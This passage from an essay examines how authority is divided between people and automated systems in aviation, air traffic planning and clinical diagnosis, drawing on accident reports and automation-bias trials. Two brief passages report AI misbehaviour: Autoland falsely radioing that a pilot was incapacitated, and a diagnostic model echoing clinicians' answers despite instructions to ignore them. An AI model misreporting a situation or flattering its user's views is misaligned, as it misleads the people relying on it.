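The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS. The Tupolev's pilots discussed the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction and they kept descending. He didn't know which commands either crew had received from TCAS. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS commands, and all 71 people on board died, many of them children on a school trip.

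In its 2004 report, Germany's accident investigation bureau blamed the late warning, the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS command, and the way the industry had introduced TCAS. The rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual called the controller's instructions the most important protection against collision and treated TCAS as an additional aid. But TCAS works as intended only if both crews obey it, or at least if neither does the opposite. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners had come very close to colliding after a controller's instruction similarly contradicted TCAS.

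In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such a command, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path.

The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed only the controller or only the machine. Under the new rule, the machine takes priority because it coordinates the two aircraft directly and because a controller may be handling many others. Pilots may still disobey the machine when they can see that obeying would be dangerous. People chose this rule in advance, after public investigation, so a crew does not have to decide in half a minute which to obey.

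### Air France 447: an abrupt return of control

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of engine thrust. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft by raising the nose so far that the wings lost lift.

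The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The one at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from about 35,000 to 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not make sense of what was happening. Less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, the aircraft hit the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

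France's investigation bureau, the BEA, said in its 2012 final report that the airspeed readings had been wrong for only about a minute, and that the crew could have kept the aircraft steady by holding its usual pitch and thrust. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. The displays made things worse because the bars that guide the pilot's steering disappeared and came back several times, and sometimes indicated that the pilot should raise the nose.

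At very low measured speeds, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, but it stopped when he pulled back.

This is close to what Bainbridge described. The automation worked until conditions became difficult, then gave the task to people who had little relevant practice and no time to understand the situation. The crew knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected, but they did not know why, or what the aircraft would now allow them to do.

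European regulators ordered airlines to replace the type of speed probe involved. The BEA recommended training in manual flying and stalls at high altitude, a review of the stall warning, and a study of whether to show pilots the angle at which the air meets the wing. American and European authorities later required airline pilots to train for stalls and other kinds of loss of control. Pilots also need some hand-flying between these sessions for any division of authority that returns control to them to work. How much they need is a question about keeping skills as well as dividing authority.

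### The 737 MAX: software that kept overruling the crew

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor showed that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing left the system out of the pilots' manual.

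On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read 21 degrees too high. Flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain brought it back up with switches on his control wheel. A few seconds later the software pushed it down again, and this cycle repeated more than twenty times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

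A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. With a third pilot in the cockpit to help, they turned off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely. So pilots could override MCAS, but they had to recognise an unfamiliar problem as one they had a procedure for, while also dealing with other alarms caused by the same sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's tests of how pilots would respond had not included those other alarms.

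After the crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, told airlines to use the existing procedure. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore had some warning when a sensor failed just after take-off on 10 March 2019. They turned off the electric motor, as instructed, but at high speed they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was central but objected that the investigators wrote too little about how the crew handled the aircraft, including its speed.

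Regulators around the world grounded the MAX. In November 2020 the FAA allowed it to fly again with redesigned software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. They must also train for it in a simulator.

The Ethiopian crash shows that telling pilots about a system is not enough if their means of overriding it fails in the conditions where they need it. The redesign addresses this more directly than the bulletin did, because a crew that misunderstands the problem can still overpower the system by pulling back on the control column, which most pilots would do anyway.

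### When the machine should have the last word

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, preoccupied with a target, or unconscious from a hard turn. According to the US Air Force, such crashes had caused about three quarters of pilot deaths in the F-16. In 2014 the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot.

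In May 2016 a student pilot training in Arizona passed out during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived towards the desert while an instructor in another aircraft shouted at him to recover. The automatic system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and he regained consciousness. By the early 2020s Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Any such count depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the system, but there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious.

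Garmin's Autoland can fly some small aircraft for the rest of the flight if the pilot collapses. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically. It selects an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, reports its actions to controllers by radio, lands and stops the engines. The FAA first approved it in 2020.

Autoland's first full use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a King Air turboprop lost cabin pressure over Colorado with two pilots and no passengers aboard. The system started by itself. The pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious, but according to their company they chose to leave it on because of the cloud, ice and mountains and because they did not know what else might have failed. It landed them safely near Denver. During the flight, it automatically radioed controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, which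 was untrue. Controllers would clear the runway in either case, but anyone on the ground who relied on that message would have misunderstood who was in command.

| System | Who chooses the manoeuvre | Who carries it out | How the pilot can refuse or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Machine | Pilot | Disobey, if obeying would endanger the aircraft |
| Original MCAS | Machine | Machine | Switches on the control wheel stop it briefly; cutting the motor stops it, but leaves only a hand wheel |
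| Ground-collision avoidance | Machine | Machine | Override it at any time |
| Autoland | Machine | Machine | Disconnect the autopilot |

In the successful cases, people agree almost completely about the goal, such as keeping the aircraft from hitting a mountain. Nobody can do the job in time, because only seconds remain or no pilot is fit to fly. A pilot who is able to take control can do so easily. These conditions largely match the questions about values, time and reversibility that apply to handing over any moral decision.

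They are not sufficient, however. MCAS also had a goal that pilots shared and had to act quickly, but it failed because it relied on one sensor and acted when there was no danger. The engineers who developed ground-collision avoidance ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing crashes after both. Fighter pilots fly low and fast on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept taking the controls. The software therefore waits until a capable pilot would already have reacted, which avoids most disputes over who is in charge.

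### One pilot in the cruise

On long flights, airlines carry three or four pilots so that some can rest while two remain at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed cutting this to two pilots, who would fly the take-off and landing together but take turns resting during the cruise. Regulators call this extended minimum-crew operations. It would save airlines money and help them manage a pilot shortage. Supporters argue that better automation could do much of the second pilot's work during this quiet part of the flight.

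The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The results, published in 2025, did not support it for the time being. The researchers could not sufficiently show that such flights, with today's cockpits, would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls.

They were concerned that the lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing, and that no colleague would be there to catch mistakes. Even going to the toilet becomes difficult. The resting pilot, if called back in an emergency, may need some time to shake off grogginess after sleep. On Air France 447, the captain had been away for only about ten minutes but came back too late to understand what was happening, and that flight still had two pilots at the controls while he was gone.

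The study found a lack of proof but did not find that reduced crews would cause more accidents. Technology that monitors a pilot's alertness or detects mistakes could change the result, but some of what a second pilot contributes would still be hard to replace. For example, if a passenger may be having a stroke, two pilots can argue about whether to divert, and the junior one can say that the captain is underestimating the danger, which an automatic check of the fuel calculation doesn't do.

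### The dispute over SMART

The most recent dispute about authority concerns people on the ground. On 21 September 2026 the FAA, which also runs American air traffic control, began using a system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington, DC. The FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control* announced that SMART would combine 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and the number of controllers at work, and make recommendations about airspace and schedules.

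Ortutay and Funk (2026), in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, report that a team near Washington studies SMART's output and sends recommendations to the FAA's national command centre, which passes them to controllers around the country to consider. At present the FAA marks off bad weather in large rectangles, and SMART should let aircraft use the safe gaps between storms. In terms of the four functions, SMART gathers and analyses information and suggests a choice, and people decide and act.

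Phillip Buckendorf, who runs SMART's developer, Air Space Intelligence, told NPR that the AI does the computation and the human operators "are the decider, they are the judge". According to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026), the FAA also says that its specialists check the recommendations and controllers have the final say.

The controllers' union told Flying magazine that it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART (Daleo, 2026, *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*). Major airlines had taken part and largely supported the system, though some in the industry doubted that it was ready. On 9 October, twenty-five Democratic lawmakers asked the government to pause SMART (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Must Pause Use of AI-Based SMART ATC System, Lawmakers Say*).

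In their letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), the lawmakers cite research on automation bias, especially among overworked people, at a time when the country has too few controllers. They contend that some front-line staff learned of SMART only days before it arrived, or not at all. They ask which AI models the system uses, how the FAA tested them in severe weather or with poor data, and what training staff received.

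Its best questions are about overriding recommendations: how much weight a controller should give one, whether she can reject one that her facility's managers have already accepted, and whether anyone records the rejection and later checks who was right. A rule that gives controllers the final say means little until the FAA can answer these questions. The people between SMART and the aircraft may also be a weaker safeguard than they seem, since each may assume that the previous person did the checking.

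Don Beyer, a sceptical congressman from Virginia, said a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his concerns (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). On 13 October, however, House Democrats asked Congress's audit office to examine the software because they feared it might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information.

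The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national expansion, but the FAA expanded SMART to all 22 of its regional control centres on 10 November, after 50 days. By then, according to agency figures reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026), SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. These results are encouraging, but they are not much evidence, because they measure efficiency rather than safety and do not show what experienced staff would have done with those flights without SMART.

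Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped flights across the country. The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause and pointed out that it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats wrote again, asking for proof that the FAA had validated SMART and raising reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace. If those reports are true, the retaliation matters more than the timetable, because a controller who fears for her job is less likely to reject the machine's advice.

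The dispute is partly about politics, and nobody has shown that SMART has made flying less safe. But SMART differs from automatic collision avoidance in ways that favour human decisions. Planners usually have minutes or hours to decide, sometimes longer. Their goals can also conflict, since sending one airline's flights through a gap in the weather may delay another's. Someone has to decide how to share the delay fairly, and controllers and airlines both have good reason to want a say.

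### Leaving the moral decision to a person

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) proposes turning such arrangements into reusable "team design patterns", which describe in general terms how people and machines can divide a task and when the division should change. The researchers, who work on military systems at the Dutch research organisation TNO, expect the approach to be useful in healthcare and transport too.

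Van Diggelen and colleagues aim for meaningful human control. This generally means that a system responds to relevant human reasons and that people can trace its behaviour to someone able to answer for it. Their definition is stricter and requires people to make all the moral decisions, with enough time and information to do so. The machine may still carry out a decision that people made beforehand.

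They call such a decision "prior control", and a decision made when the problem arises "realtime control". Prior control allows more time to think but with less knowledge of the circumstances, so a good design usually combines the two. Automatic ground-collision avoidance relies on prior control, and the pilot's override adds realtime control.

The boundary between carrying out a decision and making one is not sharp. A guided torpedo carries out the decision of the people who fired it. An unmanned vessel with orders to attack whatever it classifies as a threat has more freedom to interpret what the people who gave the orders meant. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that drawing the line takes expert judgement. They define a moral decision as any decision that affects human values, which makes the line harder to draw, because almost everything an autopilot does affects somebody's safety.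 The strict condition therefore depends on how much people can plausibly claim to have decided in advance.

In one pattern, the machine handles routine work and monitors for signs that a situation is morally sensitive. When it detects them, it alerts a person, gives her the information she needs and leaves the choice to her. An airline could use this for medical emergencies. If cabin crew reported a possible stroke over the Atlantic, software could flag this as a decision for the captain and list the airports within reach, with the flying time, weather, runway and nearest suitable hospital for each. The captain would weigh the passenger's chances against the risk to everyone else of landing in bad weather, and the autopilot would then fly the route she chose.

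The handover has to come early enough for the person to act. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against giving a person a task she lacks the time or information to perform, because she would take the blame for a fault in the design. The captain in this example has several minutes, and a good system would show her how many remain before she passes the nearest airport.

Recognition is harder to get right because a machine that misses something morally important will raise no alert, and a captain who relies on alerts may then assume there is nothing to decide. A simple trigger, such as any report of illness or any change of destination, would produce some unnecessary alerts but would miss less than software that tries to judge moral importance. The captain and cabin crew also need to be able to claim a decision that the machine has not offered them.

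In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021), Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, several of whom also work at TNO, tested three patterns that gave a program different degrees of independence. Health professionals worked with the program on simulated triage, with little time and too few resources for all the patients. They felt in control of the team's moral conduct when they could quickly see the consequences of a decision. When the consequences came much later, they felt less in control and less responsible. They made little use of the program's explanations during the task, although they said afterwards that the explanations were useful.

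The study recorded how people felt in a simulation and did not establish which pattern led to better decisions. It still suggests a problem for work like air traffic planning, where a specialist may approve a route and never hear what happened to the flights her decision delayed.

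## Presenting advice so that clinicians still judge

Doctors are free to reject a computer program's advice, but this protects patients only if doctors notice when the advice is wrong. Whether they notice depends partly on when the advice appears and what it looks like.

Automation bias takes two forms, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission errors and omission errors. A radiologist makes a commission error if she recalls a healthy woman for more tests because the software marked a shadow, despite other evidence that the shadow was harmless. She makes an omission error if she overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing. Designers have to consider both, because teaching doctors to distrust alerts doesn't help patients whose tumours the software fails to mark.

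### Radiologists and wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

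Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly.

These figures show that experts can be misled, but they don't measure how often this happens in hospitals. The AI was imaginary, no patient's health was at stake, and 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which Sánchez notes is a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use. The radiologists never rated the images without suggestions, so we don't know how well they would have done alone. The problem isn't specific to AI advice, since in another experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally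 whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

Omission errors are harder to study because nothing visible happens. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system had missed a cancer in 14 of these cases. In those cases, the readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers without the AI and 39% with it. With the AI, they also moved their gaze to new points slightly less often, which suggests a less thorough search.

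On 14 cases where the system had wrongly marked something, the same readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI, compared with 21% without it. One possible reason is that a reader can inspect a marked spot and dismiss it, whereas an unmarked image doesn't show her where to look again.

Less experienced readers may be more easily misled by an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI wrongly reported one, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% with and without AI.

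Taib and colleagues' study was small, and they deliberately included many cases that the system got wrong. Hall (2026) adds in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the study tested one company's software on readers who had little experience with AI. In another eye-tracking study, reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), AI made radiologists more accurate and helped them focus more on suspicious areas. The two results are compatible because software that directs attention can improve readings when it marks the right areas and worsen them when it misses one.

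### Doctors and language models

A language model gives a doctor a diagnosis in fluent prose, which is harder to check than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

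The doctors offered sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed ones. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The course did not fully protect doctors from bad advice. The trial can't establish whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it the wrong questions, or dismissed correct suggestions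 that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

Later results are more encouraging for doctors who use AI. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 92 physicians weighed tests, treatments and risks, and those with GPT-4 did significantly better. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the cases from the 2023 trial and found that a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with doctors did improve diagnosis. They attribute the improvement to the new design, but their participants were also more used to AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with about a third in the earlier trial.

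Newer models have outperformed all of these. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, a 2026 study in *Science* found that a later model working alone scored a median of 89% on cases about managing patients. Physicians scored 34% with conventional resources and 41% with GPT-4. Written cases favour the model because someone has already questioned and examined the patient. Even so, a doctor who overrules such a model will often be wrong, so a good design has to help doctors accept correct advice as well as reject wrong advice.

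### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that AI advice can help in practice comes from MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first gave each examination a risk score. Examinations with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist, and those with a high score went to two (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The software also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*).

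*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women assigned to one of the two methods between April 2021 and December 2022. Sánchez's detection and workload figures come from an earlier analysis of the same women.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
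| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. An omission error would show up as an interval cancer. If low scores had made radiologists careless enough to outweigh the software's benefits, the AI group should have had more interval cancers. It had 12% fewer, but this could be due to chance. The researchers aimed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it. Their results were consistent with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher, so they narrowly met that target.

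The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes an optimistic view because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

MASAI does not contradict the experiments with wrong advice, because it measured the overall effect of using the software, including the cases where the software helped. Some radiologists may well have missed a cancer because of a reassuring score, but the software's successes seem to have outweighed such mistakes for the women as a group. The task also suits this kind of help, since a radiologist can check a marked area in seconds.

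### How often advice can be wrong and still help

Whether advice helps on balance depends on how often it is wrong and on what people do when it is. Suppose readers are right with probability *r* when the advice is right, *w* when it is wrong, and *b* when they work unaided. If a fraction *e* of the advice is wrong, readers with advice will be right with probability (1 − *e*)*r* + *ew*. This is better than *b* only if

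*e* < (*r* − *b*) / (*r* − *w*).

For the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, *r* was 82.3% and *w* was 45.5%. The experiment did not measure *b*. If it was 78%, the limit is 4.3 divided by 36.8, or about 12%. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the main part of the experiment, advice would have lowered their accuracy from 78% to about 71%.

The answer is very sensitive to the assumption about unaided accuracy:

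| Assumed unaided accuracy | Highest tolerable error rate, very experienced | Highest tolerable error rate, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 28% | 13% |
| 75% | 20% | 8% |
| 78% | 12% | 3% |
| 80% | 6% | advice never helps |

At the same unaided accuracy, inexperienced readers can tolerate fewer errors in the advice than experienced readers can, because they follow wrong advice more often. But their unaided accuracy is probably lower, so they also have more to gain from advice. An expert who would score 78% alone and a beginner who would score 72% can tolerate almost the same error rate.

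*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured how accurately people read X-rays before and after they saw an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. On those figures, the advice would help overall unless it was wrong more than about 74% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, the limit would be about 58%.

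The calculation treats people's reactions as fixed, but people would soon stop listening to a system that is usually wrong, so it doesn't show that such a system is good enough. The gap between 12% and 74% shows that a hospital needs to measure its own staff on its own cases. People in the X-ray study had already reached their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may help explain the difference, though the tasks and participants also differed.

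The formula also counts every mistake equally, although a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary recall. A hospital would do better to run the calculation separately for patients with and without the disease. The results from the ten British readers suggest that a system could then pass the test for false alarms but fail the one for missed cancers.

### Judging before seeing the advice

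One remedy is to have clinicians answer before they see the model's analysis. Everett and colleagues tested this with 70 American clinicians between December 2024 and January 2025. Some saw the model's analysis of a case before they answered. Others answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the model could also produce a summary that compared its analysis with the clinician's and criticised each diagnosis.

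Clinicians who saw the AI first averaged 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the clinicians who saw the AI first did significantly better, by about nine points. Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding six participants who did not follow the instructions. At least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, though people who volunteer for such a trial probably like AI already.

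This result is limited as evidence against judging first because the model was usually right. When advice is good, anything that makes people follow it less will make them less accurate. The trial wasn't designed to show which order protects patients better when the advice is wrong. Even this helpful system made some answers worse. Among clinicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% after they saw the AI's advice.

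In the trial, the software also passed the clinician's answers to the model along with the case, and the model tended to agree with them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. What the clinician takes for a second opinion is therefore partly her own. The software could avoid this by sending the model only the facts of the case and withholding the clinician's answers until the comparison.

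Screening programmes can keep the radiologists' opinions completely separate from the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The software could therefore add suspicious cases but could not lead a radiologist to overlook one during the first reading. Because two radiologists still read every mammogram, this design does not achieve the large reduction in work that MASAI did.

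### Making people stop and think

Judging before seeing the advice is an example of what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts the easy response and makes someone think. Others delay the advice or prompt the user to consider why it might be wrong. Clinicians used such methods long before AI, including checklists and "time-outs" in which a team reconsiders a diagnosis.

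In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, cognitive forcing functions reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than showing explanations did. They mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and people tended to dislike the designs that worked best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, because users often found the most effective interventions frustrating or cumbersome.

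Forcing people to think can also make them reject good advice. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), forcing functions reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones, which cancelled much of the benefit. Sánchez gives another reason to expect only modest benefits. Doctors make mistakes about as often from lack of knowledge as from hasty thinking, and pausing to think doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

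The most discouraging result comes from psychiatry. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants made decisions about patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not much enjoy thinking hard. A hospital can't select all its staff for this trait, so it should test a pause on its own staff before requiring it. It might also reserve the pause for decisions that are hard to reverse, where a minute's delay matters little by comparison.

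### Showing how sure the machine is

A system that is right nine times out of ten would be much safer if it could indicate which answers were likely to be wrong. In comments published by RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the trial with planted errors in Pakistan, tested a version of the first idea with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases, and three of ChatGPT's recommendations again contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each recommendation, this half saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based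 on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points, but this is still some of the best evidence for any remedy because it comes from a randomised trial with doctors and a fairly recent model. The cues also take little effort to use, since the user only has to glance at a coloured light.

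There are two reasons for caution. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and such errors may be easier for other models to detect than language models' own mistakes. If all the models miss the same error, the light will be green when it should be red. The physicians may also have transferred their trust from the recommendation to the light without thinking more carefully about the patient. If so, the light would still help when it was right, but a wrong green light might be worse than no light. A further trial could test this by making some of the lights wrong.

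### When explanations help

Sánchez doubts that explanations that software constructs after reaching its answer will help doctors notice bad reasoning, as designers often hope they will. These explanations only approximate how the system got there, and two methods of producing them can give contradictory accounts of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may increase a doctor's trust without making her better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

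*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking the answer easier than solving the problem from scratch. A clinician can quickly check an explanation such as "see the white spot at the upper left", but six paragraphs of plausible reasoning about a rare disease may be no easier to check than working out the diagnosis unaided.

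The format of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, while others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

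The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points above those who worked alone. The list of five diagnoses brought no clear benefit, although doctors usually think it good practice to consider several. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, whereas the step-by-step group followed wrong diagnoses in about 30%. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so people stop looking for other diagnoses.

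The researchers think the step-by-step reasoning worked because it let radiologists check the model, but some of their own results make this doubtful. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also made GPT-4's diagnoses slightly more accurate. The advantage disappeared in cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, though those cases also left less room for a difference. When the diagnosis was correct but the reasoning contained a mistake, radiologists in the step-by-step group still accepted the diagnosis 94% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound. If they had been checking the reasoning carefully, they would presumably have objected more often.

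### Advice that asks questions

The software could also present evidence without drawing a conclusion. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that most forcing functions still focus on the machine's recommendation because they explain only the machine's answer. It proposes hypothesis-driven support, in which the doctor names a diagnosis she is considering and the software shows her the evidence for and against it. If she suspects pneumonia, for example, it might point out that the patient has no fever and prompt her to consider other causes of the cough.

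This approach fits the aim of keeping judgement with people better than the other remedies do, and Delacroix's proposal to unsettle users' moral habits goes further in the same direction. But the doctor has to do more, because she must come up with the hypotheses herself. If the right diagnosis never occurs to her, evidence about the wrong ones may not lead her to it.

The evidence for holding back answers is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people who saw part of the AI's solution relied less on its wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. Seeing the complete solution worked even better, perhaps because it was easier to check. The summaries in Everett and colleagues' trial criticised clinicians' diagnoses but appeared alongside the model's answers, so we can't tell how much the criticism contributed. A fair test would give one group the model's questions and another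 its conclusions, and include cases where the model is wrong.

A sensible arrangement for a hospital choosing today might be software that shows advice the doctor can check quickly, displays a tested warning when the advice is unreliable, and asks for her view before showing the advice only when a mistake would be serious. None of these trials tested that combination. The case for asking first is also stronger if the hospital wants doctors to keep their skills, but a single session cannot measure whether asking first helps them do so.

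### From scans to moral judgement

Most of these experiments concern questions with a right answer. A biopsy can show whether a lump was cancer, so researchers can tell when the advice was wrong. But two thoughtful nurses may disagree about whether to restrain a confused patient who keeps pulling out his drip. No one can calculate a tolerable error rate for such questions until people agree on which answers are errors.

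The psychiatric experiment comes closer to moral judgement than the others. Whether a patient will become violent is a factual question, but a clinician who acts on the prediction may restrict the patient's freedom. All three forcing designs failed in this experiment, which is a reason not to assume that a pause will protect moral judgement. It is only one experiment, however, and we learn more from it about following a risk estimate than about deciding how much risk justifies detaining someone.

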